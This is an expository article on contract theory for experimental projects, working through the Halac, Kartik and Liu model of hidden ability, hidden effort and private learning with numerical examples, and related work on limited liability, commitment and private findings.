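# Long-term contracts for uncertain projects when ability, effort and learning are all hidden

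## The project, the hidden facts and the efficient amount of work

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies agreements between people who have different information. One part of it, contracting for experimentation, deals with projects that may be impossible. One party pays and the other does the work, and at the start neither knows whether the project can succeed. They can find out only by trying, and every attempt uses resources. The paying party therefore has to decide how many failures to accept before she abandons the project, and to set terms of pay that lead the other party to actually try until then.

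*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies a version in which the worker also knows more than the payer about his own skill. Under its assumptions, neither hidden skill nor hidden effort alone costs the payer anything. When both are present and the project is uncertain, she generally does best by ending a less able worker's project earlier than is efficient. To explain why, this section first describes the project, what each side knows about it, and how much work would be best if nothing were hidden.

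Halac, Kartik and Liu (2013) began their October 2013 presentation of the work with an example in which Netflix hires a firm to build an algorithm that will make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. Nobody knows at the outset whether 10% is attainable in the time available. The firm knows more than Netflix about how well suited it is to the job, and Netflix cannot see how much time the firm puts in. The real Netflix ran an open contest and paid the winning team $1 million in September 2009 (UC San Diego, *Netflix Turned to Computer Science Professor for Million Dollar Competition*, 2009). A contest pays whoever reaches the target, but the question here is how Netflix would have had to pay one developer of its own choosing. Publishing has the same features. An author and a publisher may both be unsure whether an idea can become a saleable book by the deadline, the author knows more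 about his fitness to write it, and the publisher cannot see how much he works.

In economists' terms, Netflix is the principal and the developer is the agent. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) described an agent who chooses an action that affects both people's welfare. Before the agent acts, the principal sets a contract, which is a rule that bases his fee on what she can observe of the results. Arrow added that the action influences the outcome but doesn't fully determine it. If it did, the principal could infer the agent's effort from the outcome. Netflix can do this only when the developer reaches the target, which requires work. A developer who misses it may have idled, had bad luck or had an impossible job.

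### What is hidden, and when

Adverse selection means that the agent has relevant private information before he signs, here about his ability. Moral hazard means that the principal cannot observe what the agent does after signing, here his effort. Both terms come from insurance. Arrow's examples are life insurance, where some buyers know better than the company how likely they are to die young and the riskier ones buy more, and fire insurance, which makes owners less careful and can even make arson profitable. Arrow thought the insurance terms fitted only special cases and preferred "hidden information" and "hidden action", but the older terms are still used.

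Moral hazard and adverse selection differ in timing. The textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* (1999) illustrates this with two players, Smith and Jones. Under moral hazard, they start with the same information and sign a contract, and then Smith does something Jones cannot see. Under adverse selection, chance has already determined Smith's type, which Jones cannot see, before they agree on anything. This timing affects what the principal can do. She can learn a fact the agent already knows by offering him a menu of contracts and watching which one he chooses. She can influence a choice he has yet to make only through what she promises to pay afterwards.

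Private learning is harder to classify, because it is not present when the contract is signed and is not quite an action. Bergemann and Hege (1997), in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning*, studied an investor who funds an entrepreneur's uncertain venture. Both start with the same estimate of its chances. Suppose the entrepreneur secretly diverts one period's money to herself, and no success arrives. She learns nothing from this, because she knows that nothing was tried. The investor thinks the money went into the venture and becomes more pessimistic. They now disagree about the venture's chances without the investor knowing it, so the entrepreneur's hidden action has given her private knowledge. Economists working on these contracts still treat this as a central force. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (November 2026) designs the agent's bonus around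 the optimism that an agent keeps by secretly shirking.

If the agent works as the principal expects, and she has learned his ability from his choice of contract, the two hold the same belief about the project. Their beliefs differ only if he departs from the plan. The contract must still take that difference into account, because what it takes to deter him from departing depends on what he would believe if he did.

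### The model

The model comes from bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between a slot machine with known odds and one with unknown odds. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004) worked out the form in which a good machine pays at random moments and a bad one never pays, and they trace it to Rothschild (1974). The study of contracts for such problems began with Bergemann and Hege's 1998 journal article on venture capital.

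In Halac and colleagues' version, a project is either good or bad and stays that way. Neither party knows which, and both put the chance that it is good at β0. In each period the agent either works, at a cost of c, or shirks, at no cost. If he works and the project is good, he succeeds in that period with a fixed chance, λH if he is the more able, high type and λL if he is the less able, low type. If he shirks, or if the project is bad, he cannot succeed. A success is worth 1 to the principal and ends the work. The agent does not care about success for its own sake.

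The agent knows his type, but the principal knows only that he is a high type with probability μ0. Both are risk neutral, meaning each values a gamble at its average payout. Both discount the future at the same rate, so a unit of money one period from now is worth δ units today. If the agent rejects the contract, both get zero.

The principal writes the contract before any work starts and commits fully to its payment schedule, so she cannot change it even after repeated failures. The schedule can depend only on whether and when the project succeeds, because she observes neither the agent's effort nor the agent's belief about the project. With a deadline of five periods, there are six possible histories (success in one of the five periods, or no success), so a contract specifies at most six payments. The payments may vary with the date of success, and some may be negative, meaning the agent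 pays her.

One set of numbers will serve throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| β0 | Chance that the project is good, before any work | 0.8 |
| λL | Low type's chance of success per period of work on a good project | 0.2 |
| λH | High type's chance of success per period of work on a good project | 0.3 |
| c | Agent's cost of working for one period | 0.12 |
| μ0 | Chance that the agent is a high type | 0.3 |
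| δ | Weight on money one period later | 1 |

Amounts are measured relative to the value of success, so if the principal would gain $1 million from the algorithm, a period of work costs the developer $120,000. Setting δ = 1 means that neither party discounts the future, which simplifies the arithmetic.

### What failure does to the belief

Of 1,000 projects like the one in the table, 800 are good. If a low type works for one period on each project, he succeeds on a fifth of the good ones, or 160. The other 640 good projects fail, as do all 200 bad ones, so the chance that a project is good after one failure is 640 out of 840, or 0.762. If he works a second period on the remaining projects, he succeeds on another 128. That leaves 512 good projects out of 712, so the chance falls to 0.719.

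This is Bayes' rule, and it works the same way for any number of failures. Write βt for the belief at the start of period t, when the agent has worked in all t − 1 earlier periods and failed every time. For an agent with success chance λ,

βt = β0(1 − λ)^(t−1) / [β0(1 − λ)^(t−1) + (1 − β0)].

The numerator is the probability that the project is good and has failed t − 1 times. The denominator adds the probability that it is bad, in which case failure was certain. The calculation is quicker by hand using the odds that the project is good, which start at 4 to 1. Each failure multiplies these odds by 1 − λ, so they fall by a fifth per failed period for the low type and by three tenths for the high type.

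A period in which the agent shirks ends in failure whatever the project's quality, so only periods of work change the belief about that quality.

### When to give up

Now suppose that nothing is hidden, so that the principal sees the agent's ability and his effort and can simply arrange for the best amount of work. Economists call the result the first best: the outcome that maximises total surplus, which is the value of success minus the cost of the work, regardless of how the two parties split it. A period of work costs c and brings a success worth 1 with chance βt × λ. The efficient rule is to work as long as

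βt × λ ≥ c

and to abandon the project for good in the first period in which this fails. The last period that passes the test is the stopping time, tL for the low type and tH for the high type.

The rule can consider one period at a time because a success ends the project. The only news from a period of work that can affect later decisions is a failure, which makes the next period look worse. If working now loses money, working later at a lower belief loses more, so the project should stop. If working now gains money, there is no benefit from waiting. For the same reason, the rule does not depend on δ, and a patient pair and an impatient pair should give up on the same date. In most bandit problems, a rule that considers one period at a time would be wrong. *Bandit Problems*, by Bergemann and Välimäki, describes the subject as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and a player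 who explores will accept a loss today for the sake of what he may learn. In the model of Keller and colleagues, a first success reveals a machine that will go on paying, so it is efficient to keep trying even at beliefs where the next pull loses money on average.

For each of the two types, the test in each period compares the return, which is the belief times the chance of success, with c.

| Period | Low type: belief | Low type: return | High type: belief | High type: return |
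|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.160 | 0.800 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.152 | 0.737 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 0.719 | 0.144 | 0.662 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.134 | 0.578 | 0.174 |
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.124 | 0.490 | 0.147 |
| 6 | 0.567 | 0.113 | 0.402 | 0.121 |
| 7 | 0.512 | 0.102 | 0.320 | 0.096 |
| 8 | 0.456 | 0.091 | 0.248 | 0.074 |

At c = 0.12, the low type's return is high enough in period 5 but too low in period 6, so tL = 5. The high type's return is 0.1206 in period 6, just above c, but well below c in period 7, so tH = 6.

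After a low type has failed five times, the project is still more likely good than bad, with probability 0.567, but it is efficient to abandon it. A low type succeeds so slowly, even on a good project, that his work is worthwhile only if the belief is at least c/λL = 0.6. A high type's work is worthwhile down to a belief of c/λH = 0.4. Abandoning a project in this model therefore means that it is no longer worth this agent's effort, and the project may well be good.

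### Why ability cuts both ways

Ability has two opposing effects on the stopping time, so a better agent is not always worth keeping at work for longer. In the example he is, by one period, but that depends on the numbers chosen.

Ability affects the efficient amount of work in two opposing ways. Through the productivity effect, an abler agent is more likely to succeed in the coming period at any given belief that the project is good. His work is therefore worth its cost down to a belief of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for a less able agent. Through the speed-of-learning effect, an abler agent's belief falls faster after a failure, because he was more likely to succeed if the project was good. After five failures, the low type still gives the project a 57% chance of being good, while the high type gives it 40%.

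Which effect is larger depends on the initial value of λ, the chance of success. Suppose β0 = 0.8 and c = 0.12. An agent with λ = 0.16 should work for at most two periods, since he is barely worth his cost even at the start. The maximum rises to five periods at λ = 0.2 and six at 0.3, then falls to five at 0.4, four at 0.5 and two at 0.9. The agent with λ = 0.9 should stop so soon because he is so able that one failure lowers the belief from 0.8 to 0.29, and a second lowers it to 0.04.

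The productivity effect comes from Halac and colleagues' assumption that a period of work costs the same whoever does it. Bergemann and Hege instead assume that a period's cost is proportional to its chance of success. Spending more then only brings the answer sooner, so the belief at which it is efficient to stop is the same at every speed. Under that assumption, a faster agent would always use up his quota of failures sooner. With a flat cost per period, he may use it up earlier or later than a slower agent.

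Small changes in the parameters can reverse this order. If the cost of a period falls from 0.12 to 0.10 and nothing else changes, the low type should also work in periods 6 and 7, since his return in period 7 is 0.1024. The high type's return in period 7 is 0.0960, so he should still stop after six periods, and now tL = 7 and tH = 6. The order also reverses if c stays at 0.12 but the project is more promising, with β0 raised from 0.8 to 0.9. The low type should then work for up to nine periods and the high type for up to eight.

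In the table, the high type's return starts well above the low type's but falls more steeply, and drops below it between periods 6 and 7. Halac and colleagues show that the two curves always cross exactly once. If the cost of work is high, both types stop before the crossing, while the high type's return is still higher, and the high type works at least as long as the low type. If the cost is low, both may still be working after the crossing, in which case the high type stops first. A low prior β0, low abilities or a high cost favour the high type stopping later, while a high prior, a very able high type or a low cost favour the high type stopping first. The principal's problem is much harder when the high type stops first, because a high type who took the low type's contract might quit before it ended.

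### What the project is worth

The value of a plan to work for up to t periods is the sum of what each period adds. Period t matters only if all the earlier ones have failed. With chance β0(1 − λ)^(t−1) the project is good and has failed so far, and working then yields λ − c on average. With chance 1 − β0 the project is bad, and working wastes c. So period t adds

β0(1 − λ)^(t−1)(λ − c) − (1 − β0)c,

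multiplied by δ^t if the parties discount.

At c = 0.12, the low type's five periods of work add 0.040, 0.027, 0.017, 0.009 and 0.002, for a total value of 0.0951. A sixth would lose 0.003. Because the last period or two add very little, stopping this agent one period too soon would lose only a small part of the value he can produce. The high type's first period alone adds 0.120, more than the low type's whole plan, and his sixth adds only 0.0002. His total is 0.2795.

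Counting successes and costs separately gives the same totals. A low type who works until period 5 at the latest succeeds with probability 0.538 and works for 3.69 periods on average, so his total is 0.538 − 3.69 × 0.12 = 0.095. A high type succeeds with probability 0.706 and works for 3.55 periods on average. The abler agent therefore has the later deadline but works less on average, because he more often finishes before his deadline. At c = 0.10, the high type should give up first, but his total is still about twice the low type's, 0.351 against 0.176.

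At c = 0.12, the expected surplus is 0.1505, given a 0.3 probability of the high type and 0.7 of the low type. The principal's profit cannot exceed this, because either type can refuse a contract that would leave him worse off.

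## Private learning: what hidden effort does to beliefs

To earn close to the full surplus, the principal must get the agent to work in periods when she cannot see what he does. We first assume that she knows he is a low type, so his ability is not hidden. If he secretly idles through period 1, her estimate of the probability that the project is good falls from 0.8 to 0.762, while his own stays at 0.8.

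The gap between their beliefs lasts if he works from period 2 onwards and keeps failing, because his belief reflects one fewer failure than hers. At the start of period 3, his belief is 0.762 and hers is 0.719. At the start of period 5, his is 0.672 and hers is 0.621. She can't detect the gap, because a low type who works will fail in most periods even on a good project.

Hidden effort would not make the parties' beliefs diverge if both knew that the project was good. The low type's chance of success would be 0.2 in every period he worked, whether or not he had idled before. A bonus of 0.60 for success in any period would just cover his effort cost of 0.12. He would gain nothing by idling first, because he would only break even in the next period too.

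Unlike when the agent has private information before signing, under private learning the two parties also start with the same beliefs, so a menu of contracts has no types of agent to separate. The principal must instead ensure that the agent never wants to depart from the plan.

### A contract for two periods

Suppose the principal wants the low type to work for at most two periods. She pays him a bonus for a success in either period and nothing otherwise. The bonuses are easiest to find by working backward from the second period.

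If the agent has worked once and failed, he believes the project is good with probability 0.762, so his chance of success if he works in period 2 is 0.762 × 0.2 = 0.1524. He will work only if the bonus times this chance is at least 0.12, so the bonus must be at least 0.12 / 0.1524 = 0.7875.

In period 1 his chance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and a bonus of 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75 would cover the cost of that period taken by itself. But consider what he gets if he idles in period 1 and works in period 2. He still believes 0.8, so he expects

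0.16 × 0.7875 − 0.12 = 0.006.

The agent expects zero from working in both periods for bonuses of 0.75 and 0.7875, but 0.006 if he idles in period 1, so he will idle. To prevent this, the principal has to make work in period 1 worth at least 0.006 too. That work is worth 0.16 times the first bonus, less 0.12, so the first bonus must rise to 0.7875.

With both bonuses at 0.7875, the agent works in both periods. He receives 0.2268 on average and his effort costs him 0.2208, so he gains 0.006. This gain is an information rent, a payoff above his outside option that comes from private information or, in this case, from the chance to acquire it. The agent has no private information when he collects the rent, and the principal pays it so that he won't acquire any.

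If he has money, she can take the rent back by charging him 0.006 when he signs. He can't get the fee back whatever he does afterwards, so it doesn't change his incentive to work. He breaks even, and she keeps the whole surplus of 0.0672 from two periods of work.

The first bonus is higher because of the dynamic agency effect, in which pay promised for later success weakens the incentive to work now. Succeeding today ends the project, so the agent loses any chance of later pay. Working and failing also makes the agent more pessimistic about earning that pay, which he can avoid by idling because a failure without effort tells him nothing new about the project.

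The first reason applies even without learning. Suppose again that both parties know the project is good, but the principal pays 0.70 in period 2 instead of 0.60. Working in period 2 is then worth 0.02 to the agent. He loses that if he succeeds early, so the first bonus has to rise to 0.62. The principal can avoid this by keeping the later bonus at 0.60. She can't do so when the project is uncertain, because a bonus just large enough to get a discouraged agent to work is more than a hopeful agent needs.

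The two bonuses are equal because δ = 1. As Halac and colleagues stress, the agent can substitute effort across time, and if he loses nothing by waiting, a larger later bonus gives him a reason to wait. If the parties discount, the first bonus is a weighted average of 0.75 and 0.7875, with weights 1 − δ and δ. At δ = 0.9 it is 0.784, so the bonus rises slightly over time.

### When the agent cannot pay a fee

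The principal can charge the fee only if the agent can pay it. Under limited liability the agent never has to pay the principal anything, so he keeps the rent. The rent is small in the two-period contract but grows quickly with the length of the contract. The table gives the cheapest bonus that keeps a low type working for up to a given number of periods when the principal knows his ability, commits to the bonus in advance and can charge no fee. With δ = 1, the bonus is the same at every date.

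| Periods of work, at most | Bonus | Total surplus | Agent's rent | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| 2 | 0.788 | 0.0672 | 0.0060 | 0.0612 |
| 3 | 0.834 | 0.0842 | 0.0195 | 0.0647 |
| 4 | 0.893 | 0.0929 | 0.0424 | 0.0506 |
| 5 | 0.966 | 0.0951 | 0.0770 | 0.0182 |

Each extra period needs a bonus large enough to motivate an agent who has failed one more time, and the principal has to offer the same bonus in all the earlier periods. The fifth period adds 0.002 to the surplus and 0.035 to the agent's rent. The principal does best to stop after three periods, although five are efficient. If she could charge the agent a fee of 0.077, she would let him work for five periods and keep 0.0951.

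Limited liability is enough to make the principal stop too soon, even when she knows the agent's ability. Bergemann and Hege's 1998 article on venture capital has the same structure. Their investor cannot charge the entrepreneur and must instead promise her a large enough share of the venture's value that she won't divert the funds. The share changes over time, and the cost of providing it can lead the investor to end funding inefficiently early.

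### When the principal cannot commit

Lack of commitment is a separate problem, and in the two-period example it does no harm on its own. Suppose the agent can pay a fee, but the principal sets each period's terms only when that period arrives. In period 2 she would still be willing to offer 0.7875, because that bonus gives her all the surplus she expects from the period. In period 1 she would still have to offer 0.7875, and she could still charge 0.006 at the start.

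When an agent secretly idles for a period, the principal is left with a mistaken belief, and guarding against this costs her more if the agent is risk-averse. *The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2018) studies an employer and a risk-averse worker who are both unsure how hard a new job is, as when a firm installs unfamiliar equipment. The employer sees output but not effort, and can offer only one period's terms at a time. The worker has no limited liability, so she can set pay after bad output as low as she likes, and each contract gives the worker exactly the value of his outside option.

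A worker who shirks makes bad output more likely. The employer, who can't see the shirking, attributes the bad output to a hard job and next period offers terms just good enough to attract someone who thinks the job is that hard. The shirker knows his low effort may explain the output, so he thinks the job is easier than the employer does and gains from those terms. If the output instead leaves him more pessimistic than the employer, he can quit and lose little. Bhaskar, in *Dynamic Moral Hazard, Learning and Belief Manipulation*, had already found in a similar setting that such a misalignment of beliefs is always profitable for the agent.

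To deter shirking, the employer must tie today's pay more closely to today's output. A risk-neutral worker wouldn't mind, because the employer could raise his pay for good output and lower it for bad output by amounts that cancel on average, but a risk-averse worker demands compensation for the extra risk. In equilibrium the worker earns no rent, and this compensation is the employer's entire loss.

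Bhaskar and Mailath show that the problem grows with the length of the relationship, even though both parties eventually learn what the job is like and an old disagreement stops mattering. In the last period, a difference in beliefs is worth something to the worker, so the employer must strengthen incentives in the period before. Stronger incentives make a difference in beliefs worth more in that period, so she must strengthen them further in the one before that, and so on back to the start. The worker's gain from shirking and the employer's wage bill for a given period both rise at least in proportion to the number of periods remaining, and the wage bill rises exponentially if the worker's utility is the logarithm of his income. In a long enough relationship, it therefore cannot be profitable for her to induce effort in every period.

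The proof needs an assumption about output, roughly that an easier job changes the odds of each result in the same way as more effort does. With only two possible results, a mild condition is enough. The worker's outside option also must not depend much on what people learn about him. If it does, the effect can reverse. In Holmström's career-concerns model, the market pays workers according to its estimate of their talent, so they have a reason to impress, and learning encourages effort.

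How the employer should ration effort over a long relationship is much less clear. Bhaskar and Mailath computed an example in which a new employer takes over each period and cares only about that period's profit. When the chance that the job is easy is 0.65, the first employer pays for effort if the relationship lasts one, two or four periods, but not if it lasts three or five. A longer future usually makes shirking more tempting, but not if later employers will not pay for effort, because a worker gains from the optimism he keeps by shirking only in periods when someone pays him to work.

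In risky ventures, the entrepreneur often has no money for a fee and the investor can't commit to future terms. Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, studied a principal who funds an agent's experiments under these conditions. The more the agent expects to earn after a failure, the more the principal has to pay him to work now, so she has a motive to make the project's future less valuable. A principal who could commit would announce an early deadline, like the three periods in the table. Without commitment, the two parties have to rely on their expectations of each other. In the efficient equilibria, the agent experiments as much as possible at first, while the project looks most promising, and then the two parties switch to the worst equilibrium available.

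The investor can't avoid these problems just by watching how the entrepreneur spends the money. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005) finds that funding stops too early whether or not she can observe this. An investor who sees the entrepreneur divert the money learns nothing bad about the project, so she has reason to fund it again, and the entrepreneur can count on that. An investor who can't see how the money is used loses confidence after each failure, but she has to pay information rents. Her funding slows over time if she can observe its use and speeds up if she can't.

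### When the agent may find something out

In all these models the agent learns about the project only from success and failure, so he knows more than the principal only if he has shirked. But a scientist developing a drug may also see a promising result that nobody else can interpret. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, by Hongcheng Li of Yale, includes such private results. Li assumes that the principal can commit and that the agent has limited liability. Without limited liability, she could take the whole surplus, in effect by selling him the project.

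In Li's main example, work costs 1 per period, a success is worth 8, and the project is promising with chance 3/4. On a promising project, a period of work brings a success with chance 1/2 and, independently, a finding with chance 1/10. On a poor project, it brings a success with chance 1/10 and never a finding, so a finding proves that the project is promising. A finding has no value in itself and doesn't end the work. If the agent works and gets neither a success nor a finding, he becomes more pessimistic.

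If the principal also sees findings, her best contract offers 3.68 for a success in any of the first three periods, which is just enough to motivate an agent who has worked for two periods and seen nothing. If no finding has arrived by the end of the third period, she stops the project. Once a finding arrives, the agent knows that his chance of success in each period is 1/2, so she cuts the bonus to 2, which just covers his cost, and lets him work until he succeeds.

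When only the agent sees findings, the principal has to ask him to report them and guard against misbehaviour. An agent without a finding might shirk or fake one, and an agent with a finding might conceal it. Under the contract just described, shirking doesn't pay, and neither does faking, because the faker's bonus of 2 isn't worth working for at his odds. Concealing does pay, because an agent who reports a finding in period 1 earns nothing above his costs from then on. If he conceals it, he can work in period 2 for a 1/2 chance of 3.68, which is worth 0.84 to him. If he fails, he can do the same in period 3, so he expects 1.26 in all.

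The principal gets honest reports only if an agent who reports earns at least as much as he could by staying silent. She could raise the bonuses that follow a report, but she can get the same result more simply by asking for no reports and posting one bonus for each date, whatever the agent has found. In the example, the best posted bonuses are 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 in the first three periods and 2 in every later one.

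Li proves that no other contract does better, even though the principal could also use wages, severance pay and lump sums for reports. To see why, suppose she pays a little less after a report and a little more for success, so that an agent who does as he should is as well off as before. An agent who has shirked is more optimistic than if he had worked, so he expects more findings for each success and loses by the change. An agent who is hiding a finding also loses, since he already has something to report. The change makes shirking and hiding findings less attractive, which allows her to save money elsewhere. She keeps making it until an agent with a finding gains nothing by reporting it, and at that point his pay is the same as if she had posted the bonuses and never asked for reports.

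The last step requires the finding to be conclusive. Every agent with a conclusive finding then sees the same chance of success, whenever he got it, so a single list of bonuses suits them all. For findings that only raise the odds of success, Li shows only that posted bonuses come close to the best contract when the findings are nearly conclusive. The same bonuses remain optimal if the agent can prove his finding, because hard evidence would only rule out faking, and the principal is constrained by the agent's ability to conceal a finding.

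The bonuses rise during the first three periods, the research stage, even though δ = 1, whereas in the two-period contract above they were equal. They rise because work can now bring a finding as well as a success. In period 2, an agent who has seen nothing so far has a 3% chance of getting a finding without a success. The finding would let him work in period 3 for a bonus of 3.68 at much better odds, which is worth 0.84 to him. This adds 0.025 to the value of working in period 2. Since his chance of success in that period is 0.34, the principal can cut its bonus by 0.025 / 0.34, or about 0.07, and he will still work. A finding in period 1 is worth even more because two well-paid periods remain, so she can cut the first bonus further. By period 3 he has no future gain to expect from a finding, so the bonus alone must be enough to make him work.

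The drop to 2 after period 3 then separates agents by what they know. An agent with no finding stops working, while one with a finding continues until he succeeds, in what Li calls the development stage. The principal has no reason to set a deadline for this stage, because each period of work is worth 8 × 1/2 − 1 = 3 on average and the agent collects no rent.

Findings determine how long the work continues but not the rate of pay at any date. Li compares this to the US National Institutes of Health, which uses annual progress reports to decide whether a project continues but generally fixes each year's amount when it makes the award. The comparison is suggestive, though a public agency may have other reasons for setting budgets in advance.

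More frequent findings can leave both parties worse off. In another of Li's examples, a success is worth 5.5 and the chance of a finding on a promising project rises from 0.35 to 0.40 per period. If nothing were hidden, this would raise the surplus slightly, from 2.618 to 2.622. But when findings are common, getting none is a stronger sign that the project is bad, so an agent who works without success becomes pessimistic faster, and the gap in optimism between him and an agent who idles widens. A research stage of a given length therefore becomes more expensive, and the principal shortens it from three periods to two. The total surplus falls from 2.495 to 2.318. The agent bears nearly all of the loss, as his payoff drops from 0.250 to 0.077 while the principal's drops from 2.245 to 2.240.

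The agent can also be worse off when only he sees the findings. If the length of research is fixed, he gains exactly what the principal loses, because she must pay him not to conceal what he finds. But she can respond by shortening the research stage. In one example, she allows six periods when she can see the findings and five when she can't, and the agent's payoff falls from 0.347 to 0.208.

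## How each problem is solved when it comes alone

In the two-period contract, hidden effort cost the principal nothing as long as the agent could pay a fee. Halac and colleagues prove more generally that the principal can get the efficient amount of work from the agent and keep the whole surplus if she knows his ability but cannot see his effort, or sees his effort but does not know his ability. The result holds for any number of ability levels. The two cases need separate proofs because they call for opposite contracts, with payment only for success when effort is hidden and only for work when ability is hidden.

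### Selling the project

When the principal knows the agent's ability but cannot see his effort, she can do as well as if she could see it. She charges him a fee when he signs and promises to pay him 1, the full value of a success, if he succeeds by the efficient stopping time. In effect, she sells him the project and agrees to buy back the result.

1. The agent pays the price before he starts, so nothing he does later can change it.
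2. From then on he receives the full value of a success and bears the full cost of the work. Apart from the price, his gain from any plan of work is the total surplus from that plan.
3. He therefore picks the plan with the largest total surplus, which is to work until the efficient stopping time.
4. The principal knows his ability, so she can calculate that surplus and set the price equal to it.
5. The agent then expects zero, the same as if he refused, so he is willing to sign.

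In the example, the price is 0.0951 for the low type and 0.2795 for the high type. After the principal collects the price, she breaks even from then on whatever happens, because she pays 1 for something worth 1 to her.

The principal also doesn't need to know what the agent believes. A low type who secretly idles in period 1 is more optimistic than she is afterward, but he can't profit from it, because a later success pays no more than an earlier one. If the contract ends after period 5, idling leaves him only four periods to work and he loses 0.002. The deadline isn't necessary, because a low type who has failed five times would not find it worthwhile to work a sixth period.

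Instead of using the sale, the principal can pay the agent an advance and require a repayment if he hasn't succeeded by the deadline, as Halac and colleagues showed in a draft of May 2012. When nobody discounts the future, an advance of 0.9049 and a repayment of 1 give the same result as the sale in every case for the low type.

### What the sale requires

The agent must be risk neutral. If a success is worth $1 million, a low type who buys the project has a 46.2% chance of failing in all five periods and losing $695,000, counting both the price and his work. He has a 16% chance of succeeding in the first period and gaining $785,000, and he gains less if he succeeds later. These outcomes average out to zero, which is enough for a risk-neutral agent, but most people would refuse the gamble at that price. The principal could take on some of the risk by lowering both the price and the bonus,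 but if the bonus falls below $966,000, the low type quits before period 5. She can barely lower the high type's bonus, because he needs $995,000 to work in period 6.

The agent must also have the money to pay the price, which is $95,100 for the low type and $279,500 for the high type. With the smallest bonuses that still keep them working, the prices fall to about $77,000 and $276,000. An agent who can't pay keeps some of the surplus as rent, which is why the principal stopped the low type after three periods when she could charge no fee.

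Finally, the principal must keep her promise to pay for a success. A success is valuable to her and not to the agent, so once he has delivered it she could refuse to pay or offer him half. If he expects that, he won't buy. As the two-period example showed, she doesn't have to fix every future payment at the outset, but she must pay for a success in the period when it arrives.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people find contracts of this general kind. Hoppe and Schmitz (2018) let players negotiate their own contracts when one of them would choose a hidden effort. When the contract could depend on the outcome, most players agreed on terms that made high effort worthwhile. When it couldn't, most chose low effort, although letting them talk raised wages and effort substantially.

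### Paying for the work

Now suppose the principal sees the agent's effort but doesn't know his ability. She offers two contracts that both pay 0.12 for each period he works and nothing for success. She asks the low type to take the one that ends after period 5 and the high type to take the one that ends after period 6.

1. The principal sees whether the agent works in each period and can make his pay depend on it.
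2. A period of work costs every agent 0.12, whatever his ability, and she knows this.
3. Every agent therefore ends up with zero, whichever contract he takes and however long he works.
4. An agent who gets zero from every choice loses nothing by taking the contract meant for him and working until it ends.
5. The principal receives the value of any success and pays only what the work costs, so she keeps the whole surplus.

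The low type's expected wages are 0.443 and the high type's are 0.426. The principal's average profit is 0.1505, the full expected surplus, which is what she would earn if she knew the agent's type.

The principal has to pay the agent period by period, as the work is done. In their 2012 draft, Halac and colleagues considered a principal who dictates how long the agent works but makes a single payment at the start, and they concluded that the low type would generally still stop too early. This happens because an abler agent tends to finish sooner, which makes the low type's contract tempting to the high type. In the example, a five-period contract takes the low type 3.69 periods of work on average but would take the high type only 3.22. A single payment of 0.443 just covers the low type's expected cost and would leave the high type 0.056 to spare. To reduce the temptation, the principal would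 cut the low type to four periods, and her profit would fall from 0.1505 to 0.137. If she pays by the period, a high type who finishes early collects less and is no longer tempted.

### Is an indifferent agent good enough?

One objection is that the agent is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. In the example, a false report would do little harm. A low type who claimed to be a high type would work one period too many, at a loss of 0.003, and a high type who claimed to be a low type would stop one period early, at a loss of 0.0002. The agent is also indifferent between working and not working at all. Not working would do much more harm, but the principal can see him idling, so she can fine him for it.

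Halac and colleagues reply that the principal can use other contracts under which telling the truth is strictly better. Their 2013 presentation sketches a pair that relies on the two types succeeding at different rates. On top of the wage, the high type's contract could pay a bonus of 0.1 for success and charge 0.0706 at signing. The high type succeeds with probability 0.706, so he breaks even. A low type who took this contract and worked all six periods would succeed with probability 0.590 and lose 0.012 on average. The low type's contract would instead pay 0.0538 at signing and charge 0.1 for success. The low type succeeds with probability 0.538, so he breaks even, while a high type would succeed too often and lose 0.013 on average. The principal can make these losses as large as she likes by scaling up the payments.

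The idea comes from 1980s work by Crémer and McLean and by Riordan and Sappington, in which the principal offers each type a gamble that is fair only to that type. The agents must be risk-neutral and able to afford the losses. Their effort must also be visible to the principal, because a low type who has to pay when he succeeds would otherwise prefer not to work.

A small share of the profit solves the problem with much less risk. Gomes, Gottlieb and Maestri proposed this in *Experimentation and Project Selection* (2016) for a firm that knows better than its investor whether a new project is likely to be good. In the developer's case, the principal would pay 0.12 per period of work plus 1% of the net profit (the value of success less the wages). The agent's gain is then 1% of the total surplus, so he wants whatever is efficient. A low type expects 0.00095 if he reports truthfully and 0.00092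 if he claims to be a high type. The share costs the principal 0.0015 of her 0.1505, and she can make it even smaller.

These contracts address the complaint by letting the principal give the agent a strict reason to be honest at little or no cost. The plain wage contract is just the simplest version.

### When the agent's cost is the secret

The assumption that work costs everyone the same is much harder to drop. An agent's cost of work always affects his payoff, but his ability affects how often he succeeds, so it matters to his payoff only when his pay depends on success.

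Suppose both types have the low type's chance of success, 0.2, but work costs one of them 0.12 per period and the other 0.10. The principal sees all their work but not their costs. If she pays 0.12 per period for up to five periods to anyone who reports the higher cost, the lower-cost agent will report it too. He expects to work 3.69 periods and gain 0.02 in each, for a total of 0.074 above his costs. To get an honest report from him, she must let him earn at least that much.

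She can reduce his rent only by making the false report less attractive. If she ends the higher-cost contract after four periods, the rent falls by 0.0106, but she loses 0.0022 of surplus whenever the agent does have the higher cost. If 30% of agents have the lower cost, she saves 0.0032 in rent on average and loses 0.0016 in surplus, so she stops the higher-cost agent too soon. Hidden information makes the outcome inefficient even though no effort is hidden. Gambles won't help her, because both agents succeed equally often and she observes nothing that distinguishes them.

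Gomes and colleagues study a richer version of this problem. Their firm can run a safe business with a steady payoff or, with an investor's money, explore a risky project that may be good or bad. The firm privately knows the payoff from the safe business, which it gives up while it explores, and the probability that the risky project is good. The investor sees whether the firm is exploring and what it earns.

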